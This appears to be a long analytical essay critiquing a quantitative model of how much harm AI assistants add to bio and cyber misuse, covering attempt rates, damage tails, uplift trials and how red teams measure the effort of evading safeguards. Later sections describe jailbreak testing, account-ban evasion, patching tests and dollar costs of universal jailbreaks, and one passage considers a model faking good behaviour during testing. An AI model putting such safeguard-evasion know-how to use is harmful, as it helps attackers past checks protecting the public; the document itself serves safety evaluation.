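P(A) = ∫ p_A(t) f_T(t | A) dt

Here f_T(t | A) is the distribution of time invested when A is available. Uplift becomes:

U(A) = D [a(A) P(A) − a(none) P(none)]  (5)

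Rearranging separates the effect of better odds from the effect of extra attempts:

U(A) = a(none) D [P(A) − P(none)] + [a(A) − a(none)] D P(A)  (6)

If persistence stays the same, the first term is the uplift in the original model. The second term is the harm from people who would not have tried without the AI, and it remains even if safeguards reduce the first to zero.

In the worked example, with a quarter of a day of evasion per request, one extra attempt a year adds 0.39 units to an uplift of 1.71, an increase of 23%. If stronger safeguards had already cut uplift to 0.2 units, one extra attempt would more than double it. The original model holds the number of attempts fixed, and its result depends more on that number as safeguards improve.

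Computer worms are some evidence that attempts rise when success gets easier. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected between thousands and tens of millions of systems. Then security improved, and states carried out the major attacks of 2017. Halstead and Righetti infer that many actors would take advantage if attacks became easier. This seems right, but most of the early worms did not destroy data, and people willing to cause disruption aren't necessarily willing to cause mass harm.

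The size of the effect is much harder to estimate. The post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes a set of cyber risk models that split attack frequency into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, since AI could raise either. But when nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on such factors for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of actors, attempts per actor and impact, than for the other factors.

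The newcomers may also differ in persistence from the people who were already trying. Suppose the assistant attracts five extra novices a year. If they are as persistent as the existing ten, they add 1.95 units of harm, but if they all give up after 30 days, they add only 0.12. People who try because the assistant makes the project look easy could well stop when it turns out to be hard, in which case a large rise in attempts would add little harm.

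People decide whether to start before they know how well the safeguards work, so a(A) depends on the assistant's reputation, which red-teaming can't measure. A well-protected model that people believe is easy to jailbreak might attract more attackers than a less protected one known for reporting users to the police. In principle, a(A) could fall below a(none) if would-be attackers used the assistant and expected it to expose them.

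Assuming a fixed attempt rate is especially hard to defend when jailbreaks are public. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden release of a universal jailbreak and assume that the rate and spacing of attempts stay the same. The UK AI Security Institute, however, expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to grow during deployment.

### Attempts that come in clusters

In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. By the end of June, two different attackers had used them in the worms WannaCry and NotPetya. A model that assumes a steady flow of independent attempts would describe these attacks poorly.

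The average number of attempts per year is easy to misjudge when attempts are spread unevenly over time. If nine years in ten have five attempts each and the tenth has 55, the mean is ten a year. An expert who thinks of a normal year would estimate five, which would halve the estimated harm.

Clustering raises the average when the same event draws people in and improves their odds, as a leaked tool might. The expected number of successes a year is then

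E[aP] = E[a] E[P] + Cov(a, P)

where P is the average chance of success in a given year and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when busy years are also the years with better odds. If the chance of success doubles in the year with 55 attempts, the expected number of successes is 41% higher than the product of the two averages. The uplift model multiplies averages, so it would miss this.

A successful attack might instead make the next one harder by leading governments to tighten controls. Halstead and Righetti's risk model partly avoids this problem by counting only the first major worm attack of the year, but this leaves out the harm from any later ones.

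### How long attackers keep going

There is even less evidence on persistence, because court records rarely show how long an attacker was prepared to work. If the police arrest someone after four months, the file shows only that the person was prepared to work for at least that long, though they might have continued for two years. The police also have more time to notice long projects, so prosecuted cases probably include too many persistent attackers and too few who quietly stopped.

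Expert judgment about the most persistent attackers matters most. In the worked example, 5% of novices work for 360 days. With ten attempts a year, that is one such person every two years. If the experts raised that share to 10% and lowered the share who stop after a month to match, uplift would rise from 1.71 to 2.48. Nobody has the records needed to determine whether a year-long attempt happens every year or every two years.

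The worm survey is of little help here. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop a powerful exploit with three months of full-time effort. Separately, they asked whether hackers would launch an attack if able. Someone could be willing to release a finished worm but unwilling to spend three months building one.

An AI assistant that solves problems as they arise could keep people trying when they would otherwise have given up. If everyone with access to the assistant persisted 25% longer, uplift in the worked example would rise from 1.71 to 3.90. Safeguards could have the opposite effect, because repeated refusals may discourage people. If everyone with access gave up 25% sooner, uplift would fall to zero.

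### The average damage of a rare event

The third expert input, D, is a single number. For harms that happen often, such as data breaches, analysts can estimate an average from company reports and insurance claims, although insurers see only their customers' losses. For catastrophes, analysts may have one or two cases, or none.

The damage from worms can vary widely. Halstead and Righetti estimate that, in 2017, WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that halted the attack after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that with modest changes to the code, the worst versions could have caused about $100 billion in damage.

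Suppose that 90 of every 100 successful attacks cost $1 billion, nine cost $10 billion and one costs $100 billion. The mean is $2.8 billion, and the $100 billion attack accounts for more than a third of it. A record of twenty attacks would have an 82% chance of containing no $100 billion attack. The other attacks average only $1.8 billion, so most analysts with a record of that size would underestimate D.

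The problem can be worse with a smoother distribution. Statisticians often describe extreme losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that damage exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest damage that counts as large-scale and α measures how quickly larger losses become rare. The mean is mα/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. It is 3m if α is 1.5 and 11m if α is 1.1. With twenty recorded attacks and a true α of 1.2, the standard error of an estimate of α is about 0.27, so values of α within one standard error of 1.2 give means from about 3m to infinity.

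Damage can't be infinite, because there is only so much to destroy. But if the experts cap the distribution, the mean depends heavily on where they put the cap, and the record doesn't show where it belongs. The developer's wording of the question also matters. With α at 1.1, the median attack does 1.9m of damage, so an expert who gives the damage from a "typical" attack understates D almost sixfold.

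D and the chance of success both depend on the cutoff m, so they also need to be estimated with the same value of m. If one group of experts estimates the average damage of attacks that kill at least a thousand people, and another estimates a novice's chance of killing at least ten, multiplying the two estimates overstates the risk.

### Making attacks less damaging

Measures that make society more resilient lower either D or the success curves, as Clymer and colleagues note. Restoring computers from backups limits the damage of an attack that has already succeeded, so it lowers D. Finding and fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them makes success less likely, and lowers the curves. (The US defence research agency DARPA has run a competition to do this with AI.)

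In the worked example, halving D cuts uplift from 1.71 to 0.85 without any change to the AI or its safeguards. To get the same reduction from safeguards, the developer would have to raise the evasion time from 0.25 to 0.35 days per request.

A measure that lowers all the success curves by the same proportion works the same way, but one that blocks only the routes that don't involve AI raises uplift. If a government removes dangerous instructions from public websites, halving p_none, while the assistant retains them and p_post stays the same, uplift rises from 1.71 to 2.80. The developer is then more likely to exceed a threshold set on uplift, even though the risk with the assistant available hasn't increased, because more of the remaining harm depends on the assistant.

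The AI could also strengthen defences, and some developers might argue that this makes a release safe on balance even if people misuse the model. In equation 5, D would then depend on A, as the attempt rate does. If releasing the assistant in the worked example reduced the damage of every successful attack by 20%, uplift would fall from 1.71 to 0.93, and a 44% reduction would bring it to zero. A developer making this argument would need evidence that defenders adopt the AI quickly enough, and would have to count the reduction only from the date they adopt it.

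## Estimating success with and without the AI

The experts also estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed. Clymer and colleagues have them judge p_none, the chance of success without the assistant, directly. To estimate p_pre, the chance with an unrestricted assistant, and Q, the daily number of harmful requests, they can use capability tests and uplift trials. An uplift trial compares how well people do in two groups, one given an AI assistant and the other only the internet. "Uplift" here means a gain in a person's ability, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains, and not the added annual harm that the 2025 model calculates.

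### The chance without AI

A cautious expert guesses high for most inputs but low for p_none, because the model subtracts the harm that would occur without the assistant. In the worked example, annual harm is 3.90 units with the safeguarded assistant and 2.19 units without it. If the experts double p_none, the harm without the assistant rises to 4.39 units and the estimated uplift disappears.

Experts disagree about p_none for biological misuse partly because they disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people learn at the laboratory bench. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) describes the usual view, that no textbook can replace the experience needed to work out why an experiment failed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs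 only basic laboratory skills. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, p_none and p_pre are both low and close together, since a chatbot can't do the laboratory work. But if the main obstacle is knowledge, an AI that supplies it could make p_pre much higher than p_none.

The meaning of "without AI" is also unclear when other companies' models are already available. Suppose those models double p_none in the worked example. The new assistant then adds 4.39 units without safeguards, down from 6.58, and none with safeguards. But every developer could count the others' models in its baseline this way, and then no single release would ever appear to add much harm.

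### A randomized trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports what was then the largest trial of its kind. It had 153 participants, each with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

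Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without.

Hong and colleagues calculate that so few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on it. They therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial gain.

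The trial also tested the kind of expert judgment that the uplift model needs. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters predicted success rates of 12% with the internet alone, nearly twice the observed rate, and 27% with AI, about five times the observed rate. They expected a gap of 15 percentage points between the groups, but the trial found none, so the same errors about a real threat would have overstated uplift. Experts can also underestimate success. Participants without AI succeeded at cell culture much more often than Hong and colleagues had anticipated.

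### Trials at a desk

AI helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. The AI group also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

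Most of these novices worked with models that had safeguards, so their scores don't strictly measure p_pre. But 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, so the scores are probably close to what they would have been with unrestricted models.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote whole plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. One group used a pre-release AI model, another used an ordinary search engine, and a third planned with the search engine and revised with the AI the next day. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. The researchers found a material gain only in the radiological domain. Amazon then added safety training and updated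 its content filters, and a repeat of the test no longer showed a material gain. This kind of test measures the safeguarded assistant directly, so it doesn't need equation 4.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. On a scale of likelihood from 0 to 100%, that means ten percentage points. In the worked example, an unrestricted assistant raises the chance of success for someone who works for 360 days from 2% to 8%, which quadruples the harm but would fail the ten-point test. The experts put the average chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%, so even a several-fold gain on that rating would have fallen short of ten points.

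The newest trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is much smaller. It was a planning exercise with no laboratory work that compared an early version of the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, another AI model. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant was an extreme outlier. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices. But comparing two models can't show how much either one adds to an internet search, so the trial doesn't provide the gap between p_pre and p_none.

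### From one task to a whole pathway

The crudest way to use a trial result is to multiply p_none by the measured gain. The table shows the results for the worked example, without safeguards and with safeguards that add a quarter of a day to each request.

| Gain applied to p_none | Where it comes from | Uplift without safeguards | Uplift with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | 0.9 | 0 |
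| 2.62 | Top of the same interval | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.86 | 1.42 on each of three steps | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| 4.16 | Zhang and colleagues | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 17.98 | 2.62 on each of three steps | 37.3 | 15.3 |

These safeguards take up a third of attackers' time, which cuts their chance of success by a factor of 2.25, so an AI that raises that chance by a smaller factor gives them no uplift. Estimates of uplift are larger when the gain on a single task applies to several tasks in a row. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) uses the simplest version of this approach, giving every step in an n-step process the same chance of success p, so the chance of completing the process is pⁿ. If an AI raised p from 50% to 60% over ten steps, the chance of finishing would rise about sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

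The laboratory trial suggests that gains on individual steps don't simply multiply. If they did, three steps with a gain of 1.42 each would give 2.86, but Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives a gain of only 1.32 for the core sequence. One likely reason is that people who are good at one task tend to be good at the next, so the steps aren't independent. Easy steps also leave less room for improvement. Since 55.3% of participants succeeded at cell culture without AI, even a perfect assistant couldn't have raised that rate by more than a factor of 1.8.

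A pathway also includes steps that no trial has tested. Hong and colleagues, for example, provided the laboratory and the materials, and their participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. In cyber models, analysts sometimes treat the early steps of an attack as certain to succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that such a model leaves out the AI's help with those steps unless analysts account for it by raising the chance of success at later ones.

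A test of the whole chain, if someone has run one, provides a check on the multiplication. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates the completion rate for one type of cyberattack both ways. Multiplying the chances for each phase gives 0.084, while evidence from a full-chain test gives 0.60, about seven times as much. The paper uses the second figure and leaves the discrepancy as an open question. In the uplift model, a sevenfold error in p_pre would outweigh most differences between safeguards.

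### From eight weeks to a year

Hong and colleagues measured something close to a time-cost curve. For each task, they plotted the share of each group that had succeeded by each day of the study, and the AI group completed cell culture about six days sooner on average. But the study's 39 four-hour sessions add up to only about 20 full working days. In the worked example, attempts of 180 days or more cause four fifths of the harm without AI, so the experts would have to extrapolate the curve to cover them.

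Suppose a trial finds that after 30 days of work, people with AI are four times as likely to succeed. The AI might double the speed of everything they do, so that p_pre(t) = p_none(2t), as in the worked example. Or it might save them 30 days of preparation and then make no difference, so that p_pre(t) = p_none(t + 30). Both curves give a fourfold gain at 30 days, so the trial result fits either one. At 360 days, people with AI are still four times as likely to succeed if it doubles their speed, but only 17% more likely if it gives them a 30-day head start. Without safeguards, annual uplift is 6.58 units if the AI doubles their speed and 0.94 if it only gives them the head start.

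The published trials differ on whether AI gives people a head start or an advantage that grows over time. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but the differences in final success were not statistically significant, which looks more like a head start. In the computer-based trial, the gap widened because scores with AI kept rising on most task sets while scores without it stayed largely flat. But this pattern was measured over hours and may not hold for a project of many months.

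### From volunteers to attackers

Using the results of the laboratory trial's main analysis in the uplift model would count dropouts twice. That analysis counts the 25 of 153 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, but the model's willingness-to-pay distribution already accounts for people who give up early. The time-cost curve should give the chance of success for someone who puts in the time. For cell culture, the appropriate figures are therefore 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, which cover only participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The relative gain from AI barely changes (1.28 instead of 1.25), but both curves are higher.

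The volunteers worked four hours a day, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. A determined attacker would face none of these limits, but would have to find a place to work, obtain materials and work without hourly pay. I don't think anyone can say which differences matter more, and they may not affect both curves equally.

Attackers might also be better at using the AI than the participants in the laboratory trial. Use in the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience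 changed the gain from AI, but they could check this only for cell culture, where enough people had succeeded.

### From an older model to the current one

The laboratory and computer-based trials both used mid-2025 models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) challenges the idea that the laboratory result would carry over to newer models because a better chatbot still can't do the physical work. The paper draws on the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, and focuses on one task that started with a choice people could make entirely at a computer.

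The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having made the right choice. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most failed during the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested both correct and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 25 successes, twice the actual number. This is probably an overestimate, since those who chose a workable approach may also have been better at lab work. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that led people to choose unworkable approaches, so a new trial could find a larger gain.

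Other results suggest that novices did not make full use of the models they had. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI scored 28% on a test of practical virology questions, compared with 5% for those with only the internet. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the same test without human help. Someone who copied such a model's answers would score about twice as high as the novices with AI did.

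Repeating a human trial for every release would take too long. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting a regression that uses a model's public benchmark scores to predict the gain, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction passes a limit. This would be much cheaper, but there are few large trials to fit the regression to, and they measured different tasks. The laboratory trial also casts doubt on this approach, because models that beat experts on benchmarks had little effect on laboratory work.

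Developers can ask for judgments instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a template that describes a benchmark task and tells the estimator to imagine an AI that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The estimator then gives the success rate of a particular type of attacker at one step of an attack, with a minimum and a maximum. These estimates are easy to update for each new model, but the link between the benchmark and the attack remains a matter of judgment.

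### Help that more time would not replace

Under assumption 4, the AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires. An attempt of any length with the AI would then have the same chance of success as some longer attempt without it. The worked example satisfies this, since 180 days with an unrestricted assistant are equivalent to 360 days without one.

The assumption fails if the AI supplies something that a novice would never work out alone. Participants in the laboratory trial could make as many attempts as they liked, yet 31 of the 60 who requested materials were still using an approach that couldn't work on their last attempt. More time in the lab would not have helped them. Extra time also didn't raise the internet-only group's scores in the computer-based trial, at least over a few hours. But someone with a year could take a course, so p_none may have a higher ceiling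 than these trials suggest.

Vaccaro and colleagues measure the gain as performance with AI divided by performance without it. For someone who could achieve nothing alone, this ratio is infinite, which they treat as a "novel-capability flag" requiring the highest level of scrutiny. The 2025 model uses a difference instead, so the result stays finite. If p_none were zero in the worked example and p_pre stayed the same, uplift without safeguards would be 8.78 units.

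The calculation with safeguards is less reliable in such a case. Equation 4 spreads the AI's help evenly over all the requests, so if evading the safeguards takes a quarter of a day per request, uplift falls from 8.78 to 3.90. But if one answer provides all the help, the attacker loses a quarter of a day only once, and uplift is 8.75. Experts who estimate p_pre by asking how many weeks the AI would save could miss this kind of help altogether. It would be better to ask them for the chance of success at several lengths of attempt, with and without the AI, and to ask separately whether a few answers account for most of the difference.

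### How many requests a day

Under Assumption 6, novices aim for a fixed number of answered requests per day and would gain little from more. In the 2025 paper, experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three. During the red-team test, the developer therefore patches its models after three answered requests or at the daily update, whichever comes first. Otherwise a red teamer who found a universal jailbreak could get every request in the test answered before the next patch, although a real novice could use only a few answers in that time.

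Clymer and colleagues set the limit as an upper bound for the whole pathway because a limit that is too low would exaggerate the effort needed. If a jailbreak takes ten hours (1.25 working days) to find and the developer patches it after three answers, each answer takes 0.42 days of work. If attackers could actually get ten answers before the daily patch, each would take 0.125 days.

In equation 4, by contrast, an upper bound on Q understates the risk, and the error can be large if attackers ask most of their questions early. Suppose a novice makes four requests a day during the first 60 days of useful work and none after that. In the worked example, with a quarter of a day lost per request, a developer who used the peak rate throughout would calculate zero uplift. The correct figure is 2.36 units, because the most persistent attackers lose at most 60 days. Clymer and colleagues suggest modelling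 a changing rate to make the safety case less conservative, but here it would raise the estimated risk.

The laboratory trial offers some evidence about both parts of assumption 6. Participants in the AI group who used the AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which fits the claim that extra requests add little. The group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but that is probably too high a value for Q in equation 4, because most prompts in a real project would be harmless questions or follow-ups that no safeguard would block. With Q at 23, the assistant in the worked example would stop being worth using once evasion took 21 minutes per request, compared with two hours and 40 minutes at three requests a day. A developer could better estimate Q from the chat logs of the trial that supplied p_pre, counting only the requests that the safeguards would have blocked.

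## Measuring the effort needed to get past safeguards

Red teams supply only one input to the uplift model, the evasion cost curve E(r), which gives the extra time an attacker needs because of the safeguards to get r requests answered. Clymer and colleagues describe a test that would produce the whole curve. Most published red-team results are simpler, such as a success rate, a price or the hours to a first success, and a developer has to add assumptions to use them in equation 4.

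### Choosing the requests

Threat-modelling experts first write a set of harmful requests that a novice might make during an attempt to cause harm. The set should cover every stage of the route to harm, in the same proportions as a real attempt. Clymer and colleagues suggest taking these proportions from experts and uplift trials. The people who build the safeguards must not see the requests or learn how the experts generated them. Otherwise they could tune the safeguards to those requests, and the red team would need more time than a real attacker.

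Sharing a complete list of such requests could itself be dangerous, so the developer may use less harmful substitutes. This works only if the safeguards respond to both kinds in the same way. If the developer trained its classifiers more heavily on the substitutes than on the original requests, the test would overstate the safeguards' strength.

The mix of requests can matter as much as the safeguards do. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by the paper's co-author Davies, describes the UK institute's tests of one model. Testers needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Suppose half of a novice's requests in the worked example fall outside the protected category and are answered immediately. The average evasion time then halves to an eighth of a day per request, and uplift doubles to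 3.42 units from the 1.71 that a developer would report if it tested only the protected category.

Some threats have too many routes for any set of test tasks to cover. For malware, Clymer and colleagues propose testing a few tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate work. If testers can't get the model's help with those, they probably can't get it with the rest. The developer still needs evidence or expert judgment to show that the chosen tasks are the easy ones.

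### Choosing the testers

The hypothetical developer hires contractors for their skill at getting past safeguards and runs a bounty programme open to anyone. Contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus for pushing up the estimated risk, while bounty hunters earn money only for the requests they get answered. Nobody on the red team may own shares in the company, because shareholders gain from a release and so have a reason not to try very hard. Contractors may also get bored, so the developer drops those who do much worse than their peers.

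Testers may use anything a novice could use, including the internet, other AI models, black markets, crowd-work platforms and a cash budget. They also know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would.

Most of these choices make the red team faster than real novices, which lowers E(r) and raises the estimated risk. Nobody has published a measurement of how much faster. If novices needed three times as long as the testers in the worked example, evasion would take them three quarters of a day per request and uplift would be zero, but the developer would have calculated an uplift of 1.71. A developer that chooses testers cautiously could therefore block a release that adds no risk from novices.

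The developer also has to argue that the assistant behaves in the test as it will after release. Clymer and colleagues think it implausible that a model would fake good behaviour during testing, partly because a model with hidden goals would be unlikely to want to help novices cause mass harm.

### From graded answers to a curve

Testers can word a request however they like, since the aim is to obtain the information. They pick out the useful parts of the assistant's answers and submit them to a grader, which gives a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer the assistant gives without safeguards). They see the score and can try again. Once the score is high enough, they move on to the next request.

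Grading answers against those of the unsafeguarded assistant matters because equation 4 assumes that an attacker with r answers is as far along as someone with r answers from an unrestricted model. A grader that checked only for refusals would count a vague or wrong answer as progress.

Each tester has a curve of time spent against requests answered. Averaging these curves would understate the risk, as using an average for E(r) generally does. If one tester takes a tenth of a day per request and another takes four tenths, the uplift calculated from their average time is 1.71, but the average of their separate uplifts is 2.21. Clymer and colleagues keep the spread by combining the curves into a distribution of requests answered for each amount of time.

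The developer must also extend the curve beyond the end of the test. In the worked example, the most persistent attacker gets 480 answers in 360 days, and few red teams will get through that many requests. Suppose the testers take ten days to get the first 40 requests answered. If the developer assumes that they would have continued at the same speed, the estimated uplift is 1.71. But the testers may have learned how the safeguards work, and if each later request would take them only a tenth of a day, the estimate rises to 3.47. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious extrapolation for developers that test only periodically, though they prefer continuous testing.

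### Testing bans and patches separately

When a tester would have been banned during the main test, the developer tells them and adds time to their total instead of closing their account. Real bans would leave testers less time to look for weaknesses and make the results vary more. A separate red team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts despite the identity checks. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so experts estimate how long those would take. The developer needs to run this separate test only once for a given set of identity checks.

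Uplift can depend heavily on how long it takes to replace a banned account. Suppose the testers in the worked example lost an account after every 20 answers. If a new account takes five days to get, bans add a quarter of a day to each request, and uplift falls from 1.71 to zero. If an illegal shortcut cuts the wait to one day, uplift is 1.23. A developer that timed only the legal routes would overestimate how much risk its identity checks remove.

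Patching is harder to test because it requires jailbreaks to patch. If the safeguards are good, testers may find only one or two, and the result would then depend heavily on luck. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer make many variations of each jailbreak, give them to different testers, and measure how well the patches stop each one. This gives a steadier estimate for the jailbreaks that testers found. But variations of one jailbreak are not independent discoveries, and patches that stop most of them might do worse against an unrelated jailbreak.

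### Changes that raise or lower the estimate

An appendix to the 2025 paper lists ways to change the test. Some make it more realistic but require more work, and others make it simpler but more pessimistic.

| Choice | Measured time per answer | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong submissions cost the tester time | Longer | Lower |
| Wrong submissions cost nothing, with a limit of one every five minutes | Main design | Main design |
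| Testers know the right answers in advance | Shorter | Higher |
| Testers take requests in any order | Main design | Main design |
| Testers follow a fixed random order | Longer | Lower |
| Testers follow the order of a real attempt | Longer | Lower |
| Testers' scores depend on the stage where they have fewest answers | Somewhat longer | Somewhat lower |
| Daily number of useful requests varies over the attempt | Depends on patching | Could move either way |

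A penalty for wrong submissions imitates the time a novice loses by acting on bad advice. If one answer in four is wrong, and each wrong answer sets a novice back two days, the delay averages half a day per request. That delay alone would reduce uplift in the worked example to zero, so a developer would need good evidence for the size of the penalty. The method also requires that testers don't already know the answers, which they may if the developer repeats requests in later rounds or uses harmless substitutes with answers on the internet. Telling all testers the answers in advance removes this problem, but it makes them faster than any novice, since they can see at once where the assistant went wrong. The developer must also stop them from giving the assistant the answer and having it repeat the text. The main design falls between these two approaches, and Anthropic ran one of its bug bounty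 programmes in the same way.

Letting testers choose the order raises the estimated risk because they start with the easiest requests. Suppose half the requests in the worked example take 0.05 days and the other half 0.45, which keeps the average at 0.25. If the test ends when the testers have finished the easy half, and the developer extends their curve in a straight line, the estimated uplift is 5.06, three times the figure for the whole set. Assigning requests in random order avoids this, but Clymer and colleagues warn that the test could then understate the risk, if a random order slows testers down more than the order of a real attempt slows a novice. They also suggest modelling the stages of an attempt and starting different testers at different points in the sequence.

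As the discussion of Q showed, a lower number of requests per day raises the estimated risk in equation 4 but lowers it in the patching test. If a jailbreak takes ten hours to find and lasts for exactly one day's requests, these effects cancel, because the attacker has to find one new jailbreak for every day of useful work, whether that day involves three requests or one.

### Hours to a first universal jailbreak

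The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and reports how long its experts took. In its trends report, they needed seven hours for the more robust of two systems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how effective the final version was.

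A figure like this doesn't give E(r). The safeguards would remove almost none of the uplift if the attacker had to spend the six hours only once, and all of it if every request took that long, as with the ten-hour jailbreaks discussed earlier. The institute's testers could narrow this range by recording when they got their first, tenth and hundredth answers with patching switched on.

Comparisons between systems are more informative, because many of the unknowns are the same for each system. Davies reports that models with freely downloadable weights were about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones. He also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit). He attributes improvements in resistance to developers' effort and investment. If that is right, a developer can't assume that a more capable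 model will be harder to misuse, and has to repeat the test for each release.

### What a $58 jailbreak means

The *AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, measures the effort in dollars. In June and July 2026, its researchers tested leading models from four companies with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one or more of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

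The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the red-teamer's 500 jailbreaks, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5, 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for the other two models. An attacker who already knows what tends to work would presumably pay much less than the random search's averages.

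These prices cover only API fees. They leave out the attacker's time and the cost of replacing closed accounts, and they assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. The cost also depends on how the attacker searches. In a second calculation, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and pursues only the promising ones would pay $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5, excluding biology, where the random search found nothing. An attacker who put every candidate through a full test of 103 requests would pay $719 to $954.

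The 75% cutoff is another reason the price doesn't determine E(r). A jailbreak at the cutoff fails on a quarter of requests. Suppose a novice who has bought one needs a full day to get each of the remaining answers some other way. Evasion then averages a quarter of a day per request, and uplift is 1.71 units, ignoring the time spent on the search. If the novice can do without those answers, uplift is close to the full 6.58 units, though the price is $58 in both cases.

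### When the search finds nothing

When testing finds no universal jailbreak for a model, the estimated average cost of finding one is not finite, so FAR.AI reports a lower bound. If 1,000 candidates chosen at random from a pool all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the pool would work. An attacker choosing at random would therefore have to try more than 330 on average. FAR.AI estimates that this would cost over $14,200 for each domain, if the pool contains a universal jailbreak at all.

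The bound is well below a novice's $30,000 budget, so it doesn't show that novices couldn't afford a jailbreak. Raising it above that budget would have taken a little over twice as many failed candidates. The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so a success rate just under 3 in 1,000 would mean that about 300,000 of them work. FAR.AI gives the same bound for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't be used to rank them.

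The automated graders add more uncertainty. FAR.AI compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 responses and found that the graders missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, and it would have to work on about 98% to reach the 75% cutoff on average. In biology the graders missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would typically score about 67%.

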